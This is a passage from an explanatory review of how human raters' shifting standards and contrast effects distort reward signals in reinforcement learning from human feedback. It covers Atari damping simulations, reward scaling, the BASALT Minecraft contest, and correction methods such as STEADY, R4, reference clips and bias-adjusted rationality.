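The 98% comes from Breakout, where exponential damping reduced the average score from 24.2 to 0.4 or 0.3. The worst Pong result, −20.3, was about as bad, since random play scores roughly the same.

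But some agents did better with damping than without it. A single linear cut halfway through training raised the final score in all four games and doubled it in Beam Rider. Altogether, seven of the 24 damped results beat their undamped counterparts. The paper doesn't discuss these gains.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that agents learn worse when the trainer's standards change more often. This is broadly true of linear damping in Pong and Breakout, but in Beam Rider the exponential trainer did the least harm when it updated after every record. The researchers also say that a change halfway through had little effect. This fits the linear trainer but not the exponential one, which ruined the Breakout agent with a single cut.

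They also conclude that exponential damping does more harm than linear damping. That holds in every game when the trainer updated once or every 2 million steps. But when it updated after every record, linear damping did more harm in Pong and Space Invaders.

These exceptions may be partly due to chance. Two runs of the same learning program can end with quite different scores, and the paper doesn't report how many runs each average includes or how much their scores varied. If a linear cut halfway made no difference, it would still come out ahead in all four games one time in 16.

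The undamped scores are also surprisingly low. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) reports that well-tuned A2C scored 303 in Breakout, 745 in Space Invaders and 3,032 in Beam Rider after the same 10 million steps. In *SLM Lab* (2019), even random play scored 164 in Space Invaders, about twice the undamped agent's score.

The researchers may have counted each life as a separate episode, as many Atari training programs do. Breakout gives the player five lives, so this would lower all the scores without affecting the percentages. But even five times 24.2 is only 121, so the undamped Breakout agent was probably a weak player, and its settings may have made it unusually fragile.

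### Why should a smaller reward matter at all?

In theory, a trainer who gives exactly half as much reward for everything should teach the same behaviour. To see why, let J be the total reward that a policy can expect:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over many games. If the trainer multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, the new total is

E[cr₀ + γcr₁ + γ²cr₂ + …] = c × J.

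Suppose one policy has a J of 10 and another has a J of 8. With c at 0.1, they have totals of 1 and 0.8, so the first is still better. The same holds for any two policies, so the best policy stays the best. (With c at 0 all policies would tie, and a negative c would reverse their order.)

Pong is a slightly different case because wins and losses have different multipliers. If a won point brings w, a lost point costs l, and the agent wins with probability p, the expected reward for a point is

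pw − (1 − p)l = p(w + l) − l.

The expected reward still rises with p, so the agent should still try to win. But when l is much larger than w, the expected reward is negative for most points. Because later rewards count for less, the agent can then gain by prolonging rallies, and the best policy may shift towards slow, safe play.

The proof also requires c to be the same for every policy, whereas the simulated trainer's damping depends on how well the agent has played. With the linear damping in the earlier example, an agent with a best score of 50 that keeps scoring 50 receives 50 × 0.5, or 25, per game. One that has reached 80 and keeps scoring 80 receives 80 × 0.2, or 16. An agent that planned across thousands of games would therefore do best to stop improving at 50. A2C is unlikely to learn this strategy, because it learns from one short stretch of play at a time and can't take into account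 that a record will reduce its later rewards, so the damage must come mainly from something else.

### Old predictions and tiny rewards

One likely cause is that the critic, the part of A2C that predicts future reward, goes out of date. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020) lists common settings in which the program counts the actual rewards from five steps of play and relies on the critic's prediction for all later rewards.

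Suppose one move scores 10 points at once and another sets up 8 points that arrive much later, so the first is better. If the trainer now halves all rewards, the first move brings 5, but the critic still predicts 8 for the second. Training therefore favours the worse move until the critic learns that the second is now worth 4. A trainer that changes its standards after every record keeps making the critic's predictions wrong.

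Another likely cause is that very small rewards get lost among the other things that influence training. A2C usually includes a small bonus for unpredictable play, which keeps the agent exploring. This bonus, called an entropy bonus, typically has a weight of 0.01, and it doesn't shrink when the rewards do. In a single choice between two moves whose rewards differ by d, the combination of reward and bonus is highest when the agent picks the better move with probability

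1 / (1 + e^(−d/0.01)).

This is practically 100% if d is 1, and still over 99.9% if the trainer cuts d to 0.1, but it falls to 73% at 0.01 and 52% at 0.001. So although the best policy for the reward alone never changes, the policy that maximizes A2C's objective can become nearly random.

A2C usually adjusts its settings with RMSProp, which divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. This can partly make up for a weak signal, but it magnifies the bonus along with the reward, so it doesn't restore the balance between them.

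The Breakout agent that received a single exponential cut trained exactly like the undamped agent until halfway. If the cut had merely removed the learning signal, the agent should have stayed at the level it had reached. Instead it ended up close to random play, so something must have undone what it had learned. The entropy bonus could do this. An outdated critic could too, because it would predict large rewards and rate every move as worse than expected. But the agent had 5 million steps left, which is a long time for a critic to stay wrong, so the bonus seems the more likely cause of the lasting damage.

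More recent experiments confirm that tiny rewards can harm training even if their scale never changes. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied all the rewards in several small games by a constant from the start of training. In Catch, where a paddle has to catch a falling ball, A2C scored 0.993 with normal rewards and 0.008 with rewards a thousand times smaller, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Each result summarises 12 runs.

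A2C's sensitivity to smaller rewards depended on the game. In a simplified version of Breakout, cutting rewards to a tenth did no harm, and cutting them to a hundredth reduced performance by only about a quarter. In a simplified version of Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, cutting rewards to a tenth reduced performance by more than 99%. Freeway rewards the player only for a completed crossing, so each step may have too little influence on the reward for A2C to learn from it once rewards are cut.

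Rewards can also be too large. When Luo multiplied them by a thousand in Catch, A2C scored only 0.002. This might explain why mild damping sometimes helped in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. Researchers usually limit each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, but a single hit in Beam Rider can earn dozens of points. If the simulation used those points directly, the undamped rewards may have been too large for the learner, and the linear trainer may have helped by accident.

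### Could a different learner cope?

A learning program can reduce the effect of changes in reward scale by standardising the rewards. It subtracts the average total reward of a recent batch of games from each game's total, then divides by the standard deviation. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the trainer cuts all rewards to a tenth, the totals become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but the standardised values stay the same.

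In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) prove that standardising makes a basic policy-gradient learner (one that adjusts its policy directly from total rewards) unaffected by such changes. The proof covers any positive multiplier and any added constant, provided they stay the same within a batch. One schedule they consider shrinks rewards exponentially to less than 2% of their original size over 4,000 batches. Such a learner should therefore cope with most of the trainers that Ramesh and colleagues simulated, except in Pong, where wins and losses change differently.

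But the results depend on the method. Some programs standardise rewards using running averages over a long history, and *K-Score* (2026) warns that these cause problems when rewards change during learning. Luo also tested PopArt, a method that rescales what the critic learns. It raised A2C's score on Catch from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were a thousand times too large, but made no difference when they were a thousand times too small.

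Another protection is to treat feedback as an action's advantage, as the COACH algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues does. When a trainer's praise for a good return in Pong fades, a learner that uses praise as reward may treat the weaker praise as a sign of failure and drop the move. COACH still makes the move slightly more likely, and stops adjusting its probability once the praise stops.

Multiplying all the advantages by a positive number would do little harm either, because it makes learning slower without changing its direction, and there is no critic to go out of date. But COACH might still have failed with the trainers in the simulation, because it needs feedback that reflects a move's long-run value. Those trainers only passed on a reduced share of the game's points, which often arrive long after the moves that earned them.

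### Do people behave like the simulated trainer?

The simulated trainer's damping starts at 1 and can only fall, so it never gives more than the normal reward and never becomes less strict, however badly the agent plays. The crowdworkers, by contrast, rated an agent higher after watching a weak one. If an agent suddenly played badly, such a person's standards would fall, and the agent's next decent game would earn extra praise, which might help it recover.

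This happens because the simulated trainer's standard depends on the best score so far rather than the last game, so one lucky game makes the trainer permanently stricter. The experiment with crowdworkers measured only the effect of the previous clip, so it can't show whether that effect would last beyond a single rating. The simulated trainer more closely resembles the people who voted on chatbots. Their standards rose over many months, but they were no harsher right after seeing a strong chatbot.

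The strength of the damping may be the biggest difference. After people rated a better agent, their next rating was about half a point lower. If a rating of 1 counts as no reward, a drop from 3 to 2.5 cuts the reward from 2 to 1.5, a multiplier of 0.75. A cut that mild may do little harm, but Luo's tests don't show whether it would, because their mildest cut was to a tenth of the reward. A2C tolerated that cut in the simplified Breakout but not in Freeway. The exponential trainer probably cut rewards far more, given what happened to the Breakout agent, though nobody can check this without the exact function.

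The simulation in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* may be too mild in one respect, because it multiplies rewards by a number between 0 and 1, which never turns a reward into a punishment. The experiment with virtual dogs showed that people sometimes punish what they used to reward. If the program stores an average rating of 3 as zero, a drop from 3 to 2.5 turns neutral feedback into a penalty.

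### What would a realistic simulation look like?

A simulation based on the human data would rate whole games, as the crowdworkers did. It could subtract half a point from a game's rating if the previous game was clearly better, add half a point if it was clearly worse, and leave the rating alone if the two were similar. It should also include ordinary disagreement between raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

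A rough calculation suggests that contrast of this kind would do little harm to the training of an agent that plays at a steady level. How well its previous game went is mostly luck, and nothing it does in the current game can change that, so the shifts in ratings act mainly as extra noise. If every rating moved up or down by half a point at random, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would rise from 0.64 to 0.89, and the agent would need about 40% more ratings to learn equally well. The increase might be smaller in practice, because a good game is more likely to follow a worse one and so tends to receive the extra half point.

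The danger is greater when a reward model learns from ratings people gave at different stages of training. Early on, raters might give a 3.5 to a game that scored 30 because the games before it scored about 10. Months later, they might give a 2.5 to a game that scored 50 because the agent now usually scores 90. A reward model trained on both ratings would learn that a score of 30 is better than a score of 50.

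A realistic simulation should therefore treat the influence of the last game and the slow rise of standards as two separate effects. Researchers have measured the first effect in games, but not the second. Metz and colleagues suggest measuring it by having people rate a reference set of clips whose true reward is known, to see how far their ratings depart from that reward. If the same people repeated this every few weeks, researchers could measure how their standards changed and build those changes into the simulated trainer.

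The researchers should also run each condition many times, tune the undamped agent properly and include a learner that standardises its rewards. Otherwise they could again blame the rater for problems caused by a fragile learner.

### Agents that learned from real people

Simulated trainers are common in this field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from comparisons had been tested on people other than their inventors.

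Their own study is one of the exceptions. Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained reward models on each person's ratings, then used those models to train new agents. The raters differed a lot, and each chose to use between 4 and 12 rating levels. Even so, the agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings that exactly followed the programmed reward.

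This suggests that ordinary human inconsistency need not ruin training. It is weaker evidence about contrast effects, because people rated a fixed collection of recorded clips. They never watched one agent improve over a long period, so their standards were less likely to rise.

Ji and Chen used feedback that 50 people gave while agents were learning. After the people stopped, reward models based on their feedback guided the agents for another 15 to 50 minutes. When the researchers combined all 50 people's models by voting, the agents did better in two of the three games than agents trained on a reward designed by experts. Human feedback can therefore be useful despite its biases.

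One of their tests is relevant to changing standards. The program turned the ratings into comparisons, and it compared only ratings from the same five seconds of play. When the researchers let it compare ratings from any two moments, the agents did worse, as one would expect if people's standards had shifted during the session. But play from distant moments also differs in other ways, which could make the comparisons less useful even if every rater's standards stayed the same.

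Neither study manipulated what people had seen before. To measure the harm from contrast directly, researchers could ask two groups of people to train identical agents and show only one group a highly skilled agent every few minutes. If that group's agents scored lower, contrast would be the likely cause.

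## What makes ratings depend less on what came before?

Researchers can try to stop an earlier clip from influencing a rater, or they can correct the ratings afterwards. Only one of the methods below, showing people the game score, has been tested directly against contrast in ratings of game-playing agents. When Ramesh and colleagues tried it, people who had seen a weak agent still rated the next one much higher than people who had seen a strong one. Support for the other methods comes from arithmetic or from experiments that measured something else.

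### Comparing clips instead of rating them

Suppose two clips have qualities q₁ and q₂, and a rater has just watched a superb agent that lowers their opinion of whatever comes next by s. If they watch the two clips side by side, the shift affects both, and the difference between them is

(q₁ − s) − (q₂ − s) = q₁ − q₂.

The shift cancels, and it also cancels in the formula that Christiano and colleagues use to learn rewards from choices, because subtracting the shift s from both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. For example, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5.

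This works only if both clips get the same shift, which is doubtful when people watch them one after the other, because clip 1 follows the superb agent and clip 2 follows clip 1. If the clips are equally good and the superb agent lowers only clip 1 by 0.5, the chance that the rater picks clip 1 falls from 50% to 38%. Showing the clips in random order largely solves this, because each clip then follows the superb agent equally often.

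Contrast between the two clips being compared does less harm. If clip 2 is slightly better than clip 1, contrast makes it look much better, but the rater still picks clip 2.

Context can affect judgments even when raters compare clips side by side. Suppose a rater has only seen scores between 50 and 100, so a 10-point difference between two clips covers a fifth of the range they have in mind. After they watch an agent score 0, the same difference covers only a tenth, and they may call the clips a tie. One clip is still better, but the reward model gets conflicting evidence about how much better it is.

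Comparing two clips doesn't remove the effect of an earlier clip if that clip changes what the rater wants. In the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had watched a reckless car chose the more cautious of two drives more often. Because this shift favours one drive over the other, it doesn't cancel out in the comparison.

Kharyal and colleagues point out that comparisons also require people to assess twice as many clips to give the same number of judgements.

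### Minecraft agents with no score

The MineRL BASALT contest relied on comparisons because its tasks had no score. Teams built agents for Minecraft, a game where players explore and build in a world made of blocks. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up two animals next to a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village.

In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to have judges first read the task and watch examples of good and bad attempts. The judges would then watch two agents attempt the task in the same starting world and pick the one that did better.

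A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and the change is larger when the result is surprising or the estimates are uncertain. Beating a strong agent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one. A plain average of ratings doesn't adjust for which other agents a rater happened to see.

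*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first round took thousands of comparisons. The top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, well ahead of fourth place at 0.05. But a team's score on one task typically had a standard deviation of around 0.7, and averaging over four tasks would reduce that to roughly 0.35. The gaps among the top three were much smaller than this, and the organisers accepted that a repeat might rank them differently. A public leaderboard based on too few comparisons had put the teams in a completely different order.

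For the 2022 round, 65 crowdworkers made 3,049 comparisons, which cost nearly $15,000 in total. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report scores of 2.43 and 2.17 for two human experts, 0.73 for the best agent and −1.35 for an agent that acted at random. The team that came second explains in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) that a judge could also pick the agent that came closer to solving the task. Comparisons can therefore separate two failures that might both get a 1 out of 5.

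The judges also explained each choice in writing, and a program classified the tone of a sample of these explanations. The tone was positive in 74% of those involving the best agent and 63% of those involving the random one, not a significant difference. The judges' choices had separated the two agents much more clearly than the tone of their explanations did. Tone is a crude measure, though, and each explanation covered two agents.

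The main drawback of such scores is that they are meaningful only within the group of agents compared. If every agent improved by the same amount, the scores would not change, so the scores alone can't show whether the 2022 winner was better than the 2021 winner. Milani and colleagues released the recordings from 2022 so that new agents can compete against the same opponents.

Neither round tested whether a judge's choice depended on the previous pair. If the records show the order in which each worker judged the pairs, researchers could check this without collecting new data.

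### Would "good" or "bad" be enough?

A rater choosing between two options has less room to be inconsistent than one using a long scale. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, but nobody told the workers.

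The table shows how often people gave the same clip the same answer twice. The last column shows the agreement expected from random clicking.

| Type of feedback | Agreement | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

When ratings within two points of each other counted as a match, they were as consistent as the simple buttons. Random clicking would produce a match within this margin less often than it would on two buttons. But people don't use the whole scale evenly, and someone who only gives 6, 7 or 8 would always agree with themselves to within two points.

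The simple buttons didn't keep people's standards fixed. Between the two halves, 33 of the 45 button users changed their average by more than 5 percentage points, while ordinary changes of mind would push only about three in ten that far. Of the 45 workers who rated out of 10, 41 changed their average by more than half a point. Among the 74 people in both groups who changed this much, 48 became kinder and 26 became harsher.

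Contrast with the previous clip can't explain these changes, because nearly every clip followed the same clip both times. Something slower must have changed during the session of about half an hour, such as how used people were to the robot or how bored they were.

Yu and colleagues also designed a correction called STEADY. It sorts each rater's past scores into two groups, approval and disapproval, and adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. A 6 can count as approval from a rater who usually gives 2s and 3s, but as disapproval from one who usually gives 8s and 9s. STEADY also gives a score more weight the further it is from the other group.

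The researchers trained a separate robot program on each worker's feedback. Programs trained on corrected ratings earned on average 4.2 more points of reward than those trained on feedback from the simple buttons, and 5.1 more than those trained on raw ratings. Rewards could range from −50 to 14.

The worst results came from another correction, which tried to deal with changing standards by counting a rating as approval only if it was above the average of the rater's last 20 ratings. If the robot does well for a while, this method marks many of its good moves as bad because they are no better than its other recent moves, which amounts to adding another contrast effect.

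STEADY can adjust for generous or severe raters, but it doesn't account for what a rater saw just before a clip and isn't designed to remove contrast effects.

### Learning from the order of ratings

R4, a method by Kharyal and colleagues, trains a reward model to put clips in the same order as people's ratings. The researchers showed that R4 can recover the right order even when the ratings contain errors, if better clips get higher ratings on average.

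Contrast can violate that condition by reversing how two clips rank. But if clips of every quality follow weak and strong agents equally often, the shifts in ratings average out. R4 should therefore work despite contrast when clips come in random order, but not when weaker clips always follow weak agents and stronger clips always follow strong ones.

The eight people in the R4 study had more freedom than the Atari raters. They could practise on as many clips as they liked and skip clips they were unsure about. They could also extend the scale, for example by giving a clip −1 if it was worse than one they had already given the lowest rating of 0. This avoids one problem with fixed scales, where a rater who has already given a clip the lowest rating can't rate a worse one any lower.

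The ratings worked better with R4 than with an earlier method. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop forward earned an average return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. Both methods used the same people's ratings, so the gain came from the learning program. The study did not vary what people had seen before each clip.

In separate tests, the researchers changed the rating levels during training. Early on, the scale had several levels for poor performances. Later, they merged these into one low level and added new levels at the top. This could suit raters whose standards rise as an agent improves, but a program generated all the ratings in these tests from the true reward, so the idea wasn't tested with human raters.

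### Telling people what to judge

If people don't know what they are supposed to judge, they may compare each clip with the last one instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can make people judge in a particular way. In the study's game, a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

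Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting two coins while driving three squares away from the destination, and another shows it driving three squares towards the destination and collecting none. The first clip earns −1 and the second −3, so a person who compares total points, which researchers call partial return, prefers the first. A person who compares regret, or how far each move fell short of the best possible one, prefers the second.

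The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

| Method | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Worked | Worked |
| Train people beforehand | 10 | Worked | Worked |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Worked | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small effect | Not significant |

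Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires a reward function that real projects lack. Rewording the question is by far the easiest method. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, they tested the decision-making question again and one new wording, but neither significantly moved people towards the standard it was meant to encourage.

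The training didn't carry over to a new game, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train raters once and use them everywhere. People learned about regret in the delivery game, then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Their choices fitted the regret standard no better than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people, and those participants reported more trouble focusing. Untrained people also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

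Following a standard did not always produce better training data either. In the delivery game, people trained to add up the points did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. In the new game, training people to follow either standard improved reward learning.

These results are also less certain than their p-values suggest. The tests for trained groups treated every choice as independent, although each person made about 50, so one or two unusual people could have had a large influence.

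None of these experiments involved contrast. But regret might be a useful standard for raters prone to contrast effects, because the best move in a position doesn't depend on which agent they watched last. Researchers could train Pong raters to count moves that a perfect player would not have made, then check whether watching a strong agent still lowered their rating of the next one.

### Showing the same clip again

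Researchers can measure how far a rater's standard has moved by repeating a few fixed clips throughout a project. Because the clips don't change, a lower rating on a second viewing means that the rater's standard has changed or that the rating contains random error.

Suppose a rater judges a learning agent in week 1 and week 4, and a moderate reference clip keeps appearing among the agent's games.

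| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the reference clip | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Average rating of the agent | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Agent's rating on the week 1 standard | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The reference clip's rating fell by 0.6 points, so the rater has become stricter by that amount. Adding 0.6 to the agent's week 4 rating gives 3.5. The corrected ratings show that the agent improved, even though its raw ratings fell.

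Random error means that a single repeat isn't enough. If ratings of the same clip vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the rater sees the reference clip n times each week, the estimated shift has a standard error of

0.8 × √(2/n).

With 2 reference clips a week, the error in the estimated shift is 0.8, which is larger than the shift itself. With 32, it is 0.2. If every tenth clip is a reference clip, the rater has to watch 320 clips a week to reach that precision.

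The same method can measure immediate contrast. Suppose the reference clip's average rating is 2.6 after strong agents and 3.4 after weak ones. If the effect is equal in both directions, a researcher can add 0.4 to the rating of any moderate clip that follows a strong agent and subtract 0.4 from the rating of any that follows a weak one. Showing the reference clip after moderate agents as well would test whether the effect is equal.

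A rater who recognises a repeated reference clip may give it the same rating as before, which would hide any shift in how they judge. Three robotics experts who tried out the study by Yu and colleagues did not notice that every clip appeared twice, but a repeated full game of Pong would be easier to spot. Using several reference clips of similar quality would help.

The shift may also vary along the rating scale. A stricter rater might rate moderate play 0.6 points lower but still give hopeless play a 1 and perfect play a 5. Researchers would then need weak and strong reference clips as well, to apply a different correction at each level.

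Finally, a trainer may be stricter on purpose, to push an agent that has mastered the basics. Subtracting the shift would then remove some of the feedback meant to improve the agent's play. The correction makes sense only for ratings meant to describe how well the agent played.

### Practice clips, random order and shared clips

BASALT's plan and the R4 study both included example clips before the real judging began. Range-frequency theory predicts that this should help, because people who have already seen hopeless and perfect play will adjust their standards less after each new clip. The examples need to cover the whole range, though, because ten clips of beginners would make later clips look more impressive. Neither project compared its raters with people who had seen no examples, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

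Showing clips in random order stops contrast from favouring particular agents, though it doesn't reduce contrast in any single rating. Randomising takes no extra effort when all the clips already exist. If an agent is still learning, raters can't see its expert games in week 1 because it hasn't played them yet, but a researcher can mix older recordings into later sessions.

If several people rate clips, some clips should go to all of them. Suppose one rater averages 3.6 on 20 shared clips and another averages 3.0. Then a 3 from the second rater means about the same as a 3.6 from the first. But comparing raters on shared clips can't reveal a change that affects everyone equally. If both raters become half a point stricter over a month, the gap between them stays at 0.6, and the researcher can detect the change only by having them rate again a clip that both rated at the start.

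### Building the bias into the learning program

A learning program can also allow for bias when it interprets people's choices. The usual formula for comparisons has a more general form, in which the probability that a person picks clip 1 is

e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂)).

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably people pick the clip with the higher reward. If the rewards differ by 1, people pick the better clip 73% of the time when β is 1, but only 52% when β is 0.1. Most programs use the same β for every choice.

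Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a different β for each choice. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person, and the program sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05, so the program learns almost nothing from it.

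The researchers tested this on written questions designed to provoke well-known reasoning errors. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on these choices, 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with a β that varied.

The method's success depended heavily on how well the judging model could detect each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the model detected at least 85% of the time, but by 1 point or less for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

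Contrast would be hard to detect this way. A reasoning error is often visible in the answer that a person prefers, but a rating of 2 looks the same whether the agent played poorly or the rater had just watched an expert. The judging model would need a record of what the rater saw earlier. Ignoring suspicious ratings would also waste usable data, because contrast pushes ratings in a predictable direction that a program can correct for.

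A simple version would assume that people add an amount c to a clip's deserved rating if the previous clip was clearly worse, and subtract c if it was clearly better. The program would estimate c together with the quality of each clip. A fixed amount seems reasonable as a first attempt, since much larger differences between agents produced little or no extra contrast in the Atari experiment. The clips would have to come in random order, because if strong agents always followed weak ones, the program could not separate the effect of good play from the effect of contrast.

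This correction needs only a record of the order in which each person watched the clips, whereas reference clips require extra viewing. To test it, researchers could estimate c from half of the raters and use it to correct the other half's ratings. If the method works, a clip's average corrected rating should be the same whether people saw a weak or a strong agent first.
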